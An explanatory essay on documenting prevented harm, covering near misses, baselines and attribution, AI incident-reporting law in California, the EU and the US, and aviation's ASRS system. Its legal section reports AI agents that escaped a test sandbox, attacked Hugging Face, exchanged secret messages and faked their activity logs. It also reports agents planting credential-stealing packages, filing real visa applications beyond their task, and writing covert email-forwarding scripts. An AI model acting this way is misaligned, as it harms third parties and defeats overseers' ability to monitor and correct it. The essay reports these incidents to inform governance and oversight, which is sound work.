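# How to document harm that did not happen: near-miss reports, counts of what safeguards caught, and estimates of harm averted

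## Why prevented harm leaves no record

Prevented harm is injury, loss or damage that would have occurred without a safeguard, rule or programme. Several professions try to measure it. Aviation authorities collect reports of flights that nearly ended in an accident, nuclear regulators calculate how close a fault brought a reactor to core damage, and epidemiologists estimate how many deaths a vaccine prevented. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that regulate them now face the same task. Developers block requests, ban accounts and hold back models to prevent harms that nobody will see if the measures work.

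A precaution that prevents an accident leaves no wreckage, patients or date to record, so afterward it looks the same as a precaution against a danger that never existed. People who prepare well for a disaster often suffer little and then conclude from this that the preparation was a waste, a pattern that writers on disasters call the "preparedness paradox". People still argue this way about the millennium bug. In public health, the trouble is often lack of interest. *The paradox of prevention* illustrates this with an imaginary television series about disease prevention, in which viewers tune in each week to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

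A family with a small child has a deep swimming pool, and the parents build a fence round it with a self-latching gate. Five summers pass without an accident. One neighbour thinks the fence saved the child's life; another thinks the child was never interested in the water and the parents wasted their money. If *r* is the yearly chance of an accident without the fence, and *e* is the share of accidents that the fence stops, then the yearly chance of an accident with the fence is *r*(1 − *e*), and the risk that the fence removes is *r* × *e*. The five summers are evidence only about *r*(1 − *e*), so they cannot show which neighbour is right.

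Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of an accident each summer is 10 in 100 without a fence (*r*) and that the fence stops nine accidents in ten (*e*), which leaves a chance of 1 in 100. Now suppose instead that the chance was always 1 in 100 and the fence does nothing. In both cases, the chance of no accidents is 95% over five summers and 61% over fifty. A longer record can't distinguish the two cases, because the chance of an accident is the same in both. Crediting the fence with preventing accidents therefore requires evidence about *r* or *e* from another source.

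### From hazard to harm event

The words people use for dangers and accidents overlap, so it helps to define them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and arranged the terms as a sequence. A *hazard* is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as deep water. A *situation* is a hazard exposed to surroundings in which it could cause harm, such as deep water in a garden where a toddler plays. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the toddler falls in and a visitor who happens to be at the kitchen window runs out and rescues him. A *harm event* is one that does cause harm, as when the toddler falls in and is hurt because nobody sees him.

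Wei and Heim give the same sequence for AI. A model with a dangerous capability is a hazard, and its public release creates a situation. If the model generates a political deepfake and social media platforms take it down before it spreads, that is a near miss. If it generates a cyberweapon and attackers use it, that is a harm event. Hazards and situations are conditions rather than events, so someone has to look for them by inspecting the garden or testing the model, whereas a near miss happens at a particular moment and a witness can report it.

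Authors disagree about what must have stopped the harm for an event to count as a near miss. Wei and Heim say that a near miss generally ends well because of circumstances beyond the system's control. Dillon, who studies how people prepare for natural hazards, requires in *Close encounters* that the escape happen by chance, as when a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. The broader usage counts any event that could have caused harm and did not, so a witness can file a report before anyone has worked out why things ended well. But anyone who later claims credit for a safeguard must work that out. The visitor was at the window by luck, which is no evidence that the fence works. If anything, the event counts against the fence, since the child got past it.

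### Counterfactual, baseline, attribution, displacement

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the safeguard, in this case what would have happened that afternoon if the garden had no fence. Nobody can observe it, and it might differ from the real afternoon in more than the missing fence, because parents with no fence might have locked the back door or watched the child more closely. Anyone who credits an AI safety programme with preventing a catastrophe also has to account for the countermeasures that other people would have taken without it.

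A *baseline* is a modelled or observed world without the safeguard. Analysts use it to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the safeguard, usually across many cases at once. In an invented example, a town requires fences round garden pools, and four children drown in those pools over ten years. Three similar towns nearby have no such rule, and their average rate, adjusted for population, implies that the town should have expected ten drownings. *Harm averted* is the harm in the baseline minus the harm that occurred, here six drownings.

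Six is too many to credit to the fences. The town also ran free swimming lessons in those years, and suppose the lessons account for two of the six. Dividing a difference among its causes is called *attribution*, and it is often the hardest part of the work because a town worried about drowning tends to do several things at once. Another correction is for *displacement*, in which a blocked person reaches the same end by another route. One child who could not open the gate wandered off to a neighbour's pond and drowned there. The count covers only garden pools, so it missed this death, and subtracting it leaves three to credit to the fences.

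The correction for displacement is modest for toddlers, who mostly give up, but it could be very large for AI, where a person blocked by a safeguard may be persistent and may have another model to try.

### Four kinds of evidence

The four kinds of evidence for prevented harm, from most to least directly observed, are recorded near misses, interceptions, comparisons with people or places that lacked the safeguard, and modelled baselines.

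A recorded near miss can show that a danger is real and how it arises, but not how much harm a safeguard prevents. Near misses are valuable mainly because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. These ratios may not hold for AI, and the hospital figures cover only incidents that staff chose to report.

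Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this felt risk from the risk a statistician would calculate. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied why people underprepare for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk. Dillon calls this a resilient near miss. A vulnerable near miss is one that people remember as a disaster that almost happened, which makes them more likely to take precautions. A child's fall into a pool can be either, depending on whether the parents tell it as "he was fine" or as "thirty seconds more".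 AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, written for workplace health professionals, calls the research unequivocal that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. That is a stronger claim than Dillon's, since she holds that every near miss is open to both readings and that how people tell it makes much of the difference. A near-miss report should therefore state what harm was close and what stopped it.

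An interception is one action that a safeguard stops, such as when a child pushes the gate to the water and the latch holds. For an AI developer, it is a blocked request, a refusal, a banned account or a removed post. An interception can show that the safeguard acted, but not that harm would otherwise have followed. The child might only have fetched a ball and turned back at the water's edge. If the person at the gate was his twelve-year-old sister, a strong swimmer, the latch produced a false positive, which is a harmless action stopped by mistake. If a counter on the gate read 200 at the end of August, the family would not conclude that the fence had prevented 200 drownings. Such totals also rise and fall with the number of people pushing the gate, regardless of how good the latch is.

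Comparison gets closer to measuring the harm a safeguard prevented. The three towns without a fence rule provide a baseline from real gardens, so comparing them with towns that have the rule can show a difference in harm that occurred. It cannot show that the rule caused the difference unless the towns were alike to begin with. Towns that pass fence rules may, for example, have more careful parents. Comparison also cannot show a difference when the event is so rare that no town has had one.

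When no comparison exists, because a rule covers the whole country or the disaster has never occurred anywhere, an analyst can still model the baseline. For the pools, the analyst might multiply the number of gardens by the time small children spend in them unsupervised, and by the chance that a child alone near open water falls in. This gives an estimate of harm that nobody could have observed, but the estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions, and doubling any one input doubles it.

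The more direct kinds of evidence are generally less relevant. Near misses and interceptions are events with dates and witnesses, but they don't measure how much harm was averted. Comparisons and models do estimate that amount, but they depend on what would have happened without the safeguard, which nobody observed. A strong case therefore uses more than one kind of evidence. Near misses show that children do reach the water, interceptions show that the latch holds when they try to get through, and the comparison shows that fewer of them drown.

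### What a creditable claim contains

Because a working safeguard can leave a quiet record, anyone who sells or runs a safeguard may be tempted to cite the quiet as proof that it works, even if it does nothing. AIHA's piece alludes to the old joke about the man who snaps his fingers to keep the elephants away. To distinguish a working safeguard from a useless one, a claim needs five parts, and the town's claim might read: "Between 2015 and 2024 the rule requiring fences round garden pools prevented about three drownings of children under five (possibly none, possibly as many as six), compared with three neighbouring towns without a rule; the county health office holds the death records and the calculation."

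1. The *harm*: what, to whom and over what period. "Three drownings of children under five" is something a reader can dispute. "Safer gardens" is not.
2. The *safeguard*: one measure, with a date on which it began, so that the swimming lessons do not slip in under the heading of fences.
3. The *baseline*, with its source. Here it is three named towns, and a critic may object that one of them has a lake.
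4. The *uncertainty*. The three towns taken singly would imply seven, ten and thirteen drownings. Subtract the four that occurred, two for the lessons and one for the pond, and the fences get credit for anything between none and six. Even this range is too narrow, as it leaves out the play of chance in the town's own count of four.
5. *Who can check it*. Someone other than the claimant must be able to see the records and redo the sum.

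An estimate whose range includes zero is a better claim than "our fences save lives", because a critic can find out where it is wrong, though it is less useful for publicity. An AI developer falls short of the same standard if it announces that its filters blocked a million dangerous requests (an invented figure). It has named a safeguard and counted interceptions, but it hasn't specified the harm or a baseline, and outsiders usually can't inspect the requests.

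### Quiet years and warnings about AI

AI systems already cause harm that leaves a record. Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code. The most disputed warnings, however, are about catastrophic misuse and other disasters that would be rare and very severe. Years may pass without such a disaster, either because safeguards worked or because the danger was small.

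Psychologists have some evidence on how quiet years affect people. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which participants either read the odds of a gamble or learn them by clicking buttons and seeing the results. One choice is between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, while most who learn by clicking take the gamble, though its average loss, 3.2, is slightly worse. They choose as if the rare loss had less weight than its probability warrants. Across studies that set a risky option against a safe one, choices from description and experience differed by 18.7 percentage points on average. These are small laboratory gambles, and Hertwig and Wulff offer the extension to real dangers as a framework for research. Still, the parallel with AI is close,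 because people know about AI catastrophe from described warnings but live through the quiet years themselves.

Their example is South Korea, where people went on with breakfast after a missile launch, having lived through 147 North Korean missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. South Korea also responded to COVID-19 early and hard, which many observers attribute to its bungled response to an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015. People had become less afraid of missiles after many tests without harm, but the moderate harm from MERS had made them more afraid of an outbreak. An unnecessary warning does not always make people ignore the next one, though. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead, and the needless evacuation played only a minor part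 in their decisions when Fran approached.

Years without a catastrophe are sometimes evidence that the risk is lower than forecast. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, there is a 90% chance of ten quiet years in a row, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10, the chance of ten quiet years is only 35%. A forecaster who gave that figure should lower it after ten quiet years, unless they can show that a safeguard reduced the danger in the meantime. With AI, each generation of models changes the hazard, so quiet years under older models are weak evidence about newer ones.

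A forecaster's claim that a predicted harm was averted is only as credible as the evidence collected while no harm was occurring. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for collecting that evidence through easy reporting channels, protecting people who escalate concerns, and treating near misses as data about the health of a deployed system. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that mature high-risk industries formally use near-miss surveillance to detect trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also found that the bodies that define "AI incident" disagree on whether the term covers events that harmed nobody.

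## Deciding which AI events must be reported

Legislators, unlike researchers, must decide whether an event that harmed nobody counts as an "AI incident", because their definition determines which events a company has to report to the government. Suppose the town that required pool fences now wants families to report trouble at their pools. It could require a report whenever a child gets hurt, or whenever a child under five gets through the fence alone, hurt or not. Or it could require one after anything that seriously raised the chance of a drowning, and leave families to judge what qualifies. Laws on AI incidents use all three kinds of trigger, sometimes in a single definition.

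### Harm, event or judgement

Injuries are easy to recognise, so a rule that requires reports only after harm leads to few reports and few disputes about what belongs in them. It also spares companies from reporting every mishap. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the state's AI incident reports, has defended a narrow rule on this ground. Its spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

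A rule that requires reports only when harm occurs works better for injuries that are common and mostly minor, because a regulator can learn from the small ones before a large one happens. If the concern is a rare catastrophe, the first report may be of the catastrophe itself. Such a rule also leaves no official record of the times when a safeguard worked or somebody got lucky, and analysts need those cases to show that a safeguard prevented anything.

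A rule that names the events to be reported brings in information sooner. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a body of reports can reveal which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm. The last finding could help people who doubt AI's risks as much as people who worry about them. But legislators must think of the events in advance, and AI developers keep producing new kinds.

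A reporting rule that requires judgement, such as "anything that materially raised the risk", can cover events that nobody foresaw. But the company makes that judgement, and it may be honestly unsure and also has reasons not to report.

### California's four categories

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain"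 description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The best test of these rules so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Mission Local describes an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, which found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) discovered a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents faked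 parts of their own activity logs. The Hindustan Times's *'Significant loss of control'* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was a harm event for the company, but it was closer to a near miss when measured against the disasters that SB 53 is meant to catch. Sidhu and colleagues set out the statute's four categories of critical safety incident, and the fourth applies differently to this breach than the other three do.

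| Category in SB 53 | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that results in death or bodily injury | No. It killed and injured nobody. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No. Nothing public suggests losses on that scale. |
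| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered an injury. |
| A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. |

Agents that fake their own logs are deceiving their developer, at least on an ordinary reading. The law exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of safety test. The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. In recommendations for California published with *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, says a developer cannot judge this condition with confidence.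 It is also unclear whether the internal model that did most of the damage was large enough to be a "frontier model".

California's officials considered the case clear. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The high threshold was a political compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one would have covered the breach.

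Outsiders can't tell how well the law works for the events it does cover. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. If the first summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether any qualifying events went unreported.

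New York's RAISE Act would probably have treated the breach the same way. An early version tied reportable incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final text adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to how the act selects the models it covers. It uses the money and computing power spent on training, which are a poor guide to what an agent can do once somebody gives it tools and permissions. They would look instead at the agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They also point out that developers can't monitor models that anyone may download and run, so companies further down the supply chain would have to report too.

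### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the companies that American law calls frontier developers, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

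LawAI attributes the problem with this definition to the order in which lawmakers wrote the act. They first drafted it for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added duties for the underlying models without adapting the definition. The act's fixed reporting deadlines, in Article 73, are also for systems. They are two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days otherwise.

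On the act's wording alone, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of the year. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, the breach injured nobody, and nothing public points to a serious infringement of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property. LawAI reads "property" here as appearing to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

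The Commission has tried to close the gap in two documents. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines extends the term "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, commits developers to report such a breach when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it. Neither document binds a court, and the code is voluntary, though the Commission has said it will enforce the act according to its guidelines.

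LawAI thinks a breach "related to the model" is better read as including attacks by the model, though a company that wanted to stay silent could still argue that the phrase covers only attacks on the model, such as the theft of its weights. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, which describes a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so the Commission evidently had in mind cases where the model commits the breach. The code also lists cyberattacks by models among the risks that developers must manage. On what makes a breach "serious", LawAI points to the controls that the agents got round, the number of agents involved and their faked records.

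Another obstacle is that the act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI said the internal model behind most of the attack was "not intended for public release". But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on July 9, two days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. The act covers incidents that result even "indirectly" from a covered model, so LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the act, and that any honest report would also have to describe the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, the act would not have required a report under some readings.

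OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. This is good evidence that the European rules cover more events in practice than California's, but it doesn't settle what the European rules require, since a company can report out of caution.

### Two incidents with less of a record

Two other incidents suggest that caution varies. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported that breach.

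If the Hugging Face incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, it's hard to see why an attempt to steal the credentials of an unknown number of programmers was not. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty explains at least part of the difference. Publicity may also explain some of it. Hugging Face had already announced its breach by the time OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, so a report revealed little, whereas the RubyGems and Australian incidents became public later. A government health portal seems, if anything, more sensitive than a host of AI models, but the public does not know whether the company told European regulators about it.

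California's SB 53 probably would not have covered either incident, since no public information suggests that either caused an injury. Mission Local lists other incidents that the law did not cover. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May.

Where no rule required a report, the public record depends on what companies chose to allow. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Their account describes the agents' behaviour in detail but gives readers very little basis for judging whether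 any safeguard limited the damage.

### Adding near misses

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on September 18, 2026. Its first two recommendations are to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, evaluation and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face agents escaped. The paper also calls for independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, for rules on what data developers must preserve, and for more reliable ways to establish which agent did what. Developers would then have to plan repairs and share the lessons, and someone would check that the repairs were made. The European rules don't require outside investigation or routine sharing with other developers.

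LawAI's recommendations for California go into more detail. Developers would have to report certain events whether or not harm followed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their modification or theft
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

The Hugging Face breach fits at least two of these. Many events on the list, such as an escape from a test environment that damages nothing, would ordinarily be called near misses. LawAI classes them as critical safety incidents and keeps "near miss" for lesser events, which developers would report if they thought them material to public safety, public health or national security. For Europe, it argues that the reporting duty should cover near misses that indicate a material increase in a model's systemic risk.

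One objection to requiring near-miss reports is that regulators would receive too many to handle. Wei and Heim cite a range of up to 300 near misses for each harm event. If the top of that range held for AI, and developers had two harm events a year (an invented number), a regulator could expect 600 near-miss reports a year, or two or three every working day. An office could read that many but could not investigate them all. It would receive far more if companies had to report every blocked request. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff must sort through large volumes of automated alerts to find the real incidents.

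The usual solution is for the law to list observable events that trigger a report. A developer can then check whether one occurred without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has to report vague worries for fear of a fine. LawAI favours such triggers mainly because they reduce legal uncertainty, and that argument seems right to me. However, they don't limit the number of reports. A rule that covers any agent getting round a control would apply to one that ignores a read-only setting on a test file as well as to 700 that break into another company. Excluding the first kind of case requires a word like "significant", which the company would have to interpret. Regulators must then choose between a flood of reports and some company discretion, and I expect most to accept some discretion.

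There is also no settled way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether the same failure should count again each time it recurs. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. These filings could count as one incident, two or twenty, and a regulator who compares companies by their totals needs to know which count was used.

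Any rule that requires reporting an event also depends on somebody noticing it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of this in early October. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 runs from discovery, so a similar rule would not have shortened the delay between July and late September. LawAI wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, because otherwise a company could report fewer incidents by looking less hard for them.

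Under SB 53, large developers must send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law lets them choose which assessments to carry out, so a company that assesses less has less to disclose. LawAI proposes replacing these summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk. It also proposes giving Cal OES the power to compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

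### Changes since September 2026

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on the day GovAI's brief appeared. It gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a wider duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report is titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the report's proposals on November 18, including expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline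 for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

None of this is law yet. Legislators return on December 7, and they would have to write the new definition and choose between harm, events and judgement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The US government moved faster, though with less force. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that their main definition is of a "control incident",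 in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits or human oversight that its operator had set up. An incident counts even if its effects stay inside the company, but not if an outsider's manipulation is the primary cause. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both fit this definition easily.

The agencies separately define a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels for reporting both. Developers who follow the practices keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

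SB 53 could make voluntary federal practices like these binding on developers that opt into them. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead, after which any failure to meet it violates California law. It is unclear whether the October practices would qualify.

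Reporting rules differ in how they would treat a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on November 18. According to the Hindustan Times, one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them and sent no email. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report, because nobody was harmed and the link to catastrophic risk is remote. The European cybersecurity reading gives little basis for requiring one, since no breach took place. Under LawAI's proposal, reporting would depend on whether OpenAI thought the event material to public safety. The federal definition of a control near miss fits the event best, but nobody has to report under it. A useful report would record whether a safeguard or luck kept the scripts from running.

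The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Wider duties may also make companies more guarded. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. This worry is practical, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the state published its recommendations. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Under Europe's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI would go further and test "safe harbours" that protect those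 who report from penalties, much like those in aviation. Such protection is easier to justify for near misses, where nobody outside the company has suffered a loss, than for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim may want compensation.

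## Collecting near-miss reports: what aviation does and what AI could copy

Aviation has a safe harbour for people who report their own mistakes, and GovAI would like to test one with AI developers. Aviation's safe harbour followed a crash much like one that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided. On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared it "for the approach" while it was still 44 miles away. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude his chart gave for a later stage of the approach. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

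The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes, found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. They landed normally, looked at the chart again and realised how low they had been. Their airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had set up an anonymous reporting programme that January, so the crew reported the mistake. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the airline contacted the Dulles tower and tried the chart on several other pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and sent a notice to its own crews but not to TWA's.

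Witnesses told the NTSB that fear of punishment kept pilots and controllers from reporting unsafe conditions. But the US Air Force and TWA itself had already warned the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB listed the FAA's slowness to act among the causes of the crash.

The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA's reason for the move, quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, was that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

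### How a report moves through the system

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who has a commercial pilot's licence, describes an incident he reported. He was piloting a plane in California when he entered a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and he understood that he was cleared to enter. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could happen again with a jet nearby.

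A pilot in this position has ten days to send NASA a written report. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They choose some reports for further study and may call the reporter to clarify a point. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name and a date stamp, and deletes its own copy of those details. The anonymous record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

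The strip lets the immunity work without NASA telling the FAA who reported. If the FAA later pursues the pilot, he can produce the strip to prove that he filed in time. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. A careless near miss can therefore qualify. The pilot loses the protection if the FAA has found him in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the contents of a report for enforcement, except in criminal matters. According to AOPA, naming NASA in the rules as the recipient, rather than just some third party outside the FAA, helped to win pilots' trust.

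When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order a repair. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that crews might mistake for part of the active airfield. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. The successes NASA lists are hazards that somebody removed, and nobody can say whether any of them would have led to a crash.

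### Why voluntary reports cannot give a rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. This 22-fold increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. More people probably know about the system now, and filing online is easier than mailing a form. The yearly total also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is little evidence of how safely the remaining crews flew.

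The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. In an invented example, pilots make 1,000 altitude mistakes one year and report 10% of them, which produces 100 reports. The next year they make 600 mistakes and report 30%, which produces 180. Reports have risen by 80% while mistakes have fallen by 40%. People outside the cockpits don't know what share is reported, so they can't calculate the number of mistakes from the number of reports.

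The immunity also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot has much more to gain from filing if he knows a controller saw him stray than if nobody noticed his mistake. ASRS reports can reveal that a hazard exists and how it arises, and in October 1974 one report was enough to do so. But because some mistakes are more likely to be reported than others, the reports cannot show whether a hazard is growing or whether a repair reduced it. Anyone who claims that a repair averted harm needs to show that it reduced the hazard.

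Aviation uses other sources to calculate rates. Some occurrences must be reported to the NTSB, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, CFI Notebook's guide for flight students. Tracking systems also record aircraft positions throughout their flights, so an analyst can count how often two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other and compare the count with the amount of traffic.

### The close encounters near Washington

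On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was using a published route that ran along the river and under the approach to one of the runways. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, a helicopter over the east bank at 200 feet, the highest the route allowed, would pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

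Close encounters were common at the airport. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported the NTSB's first figures, which covered October 2021 to December 2024. In that time the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial planes and helicopters, or about 16 for every 1,000 operations. In 85 of the events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

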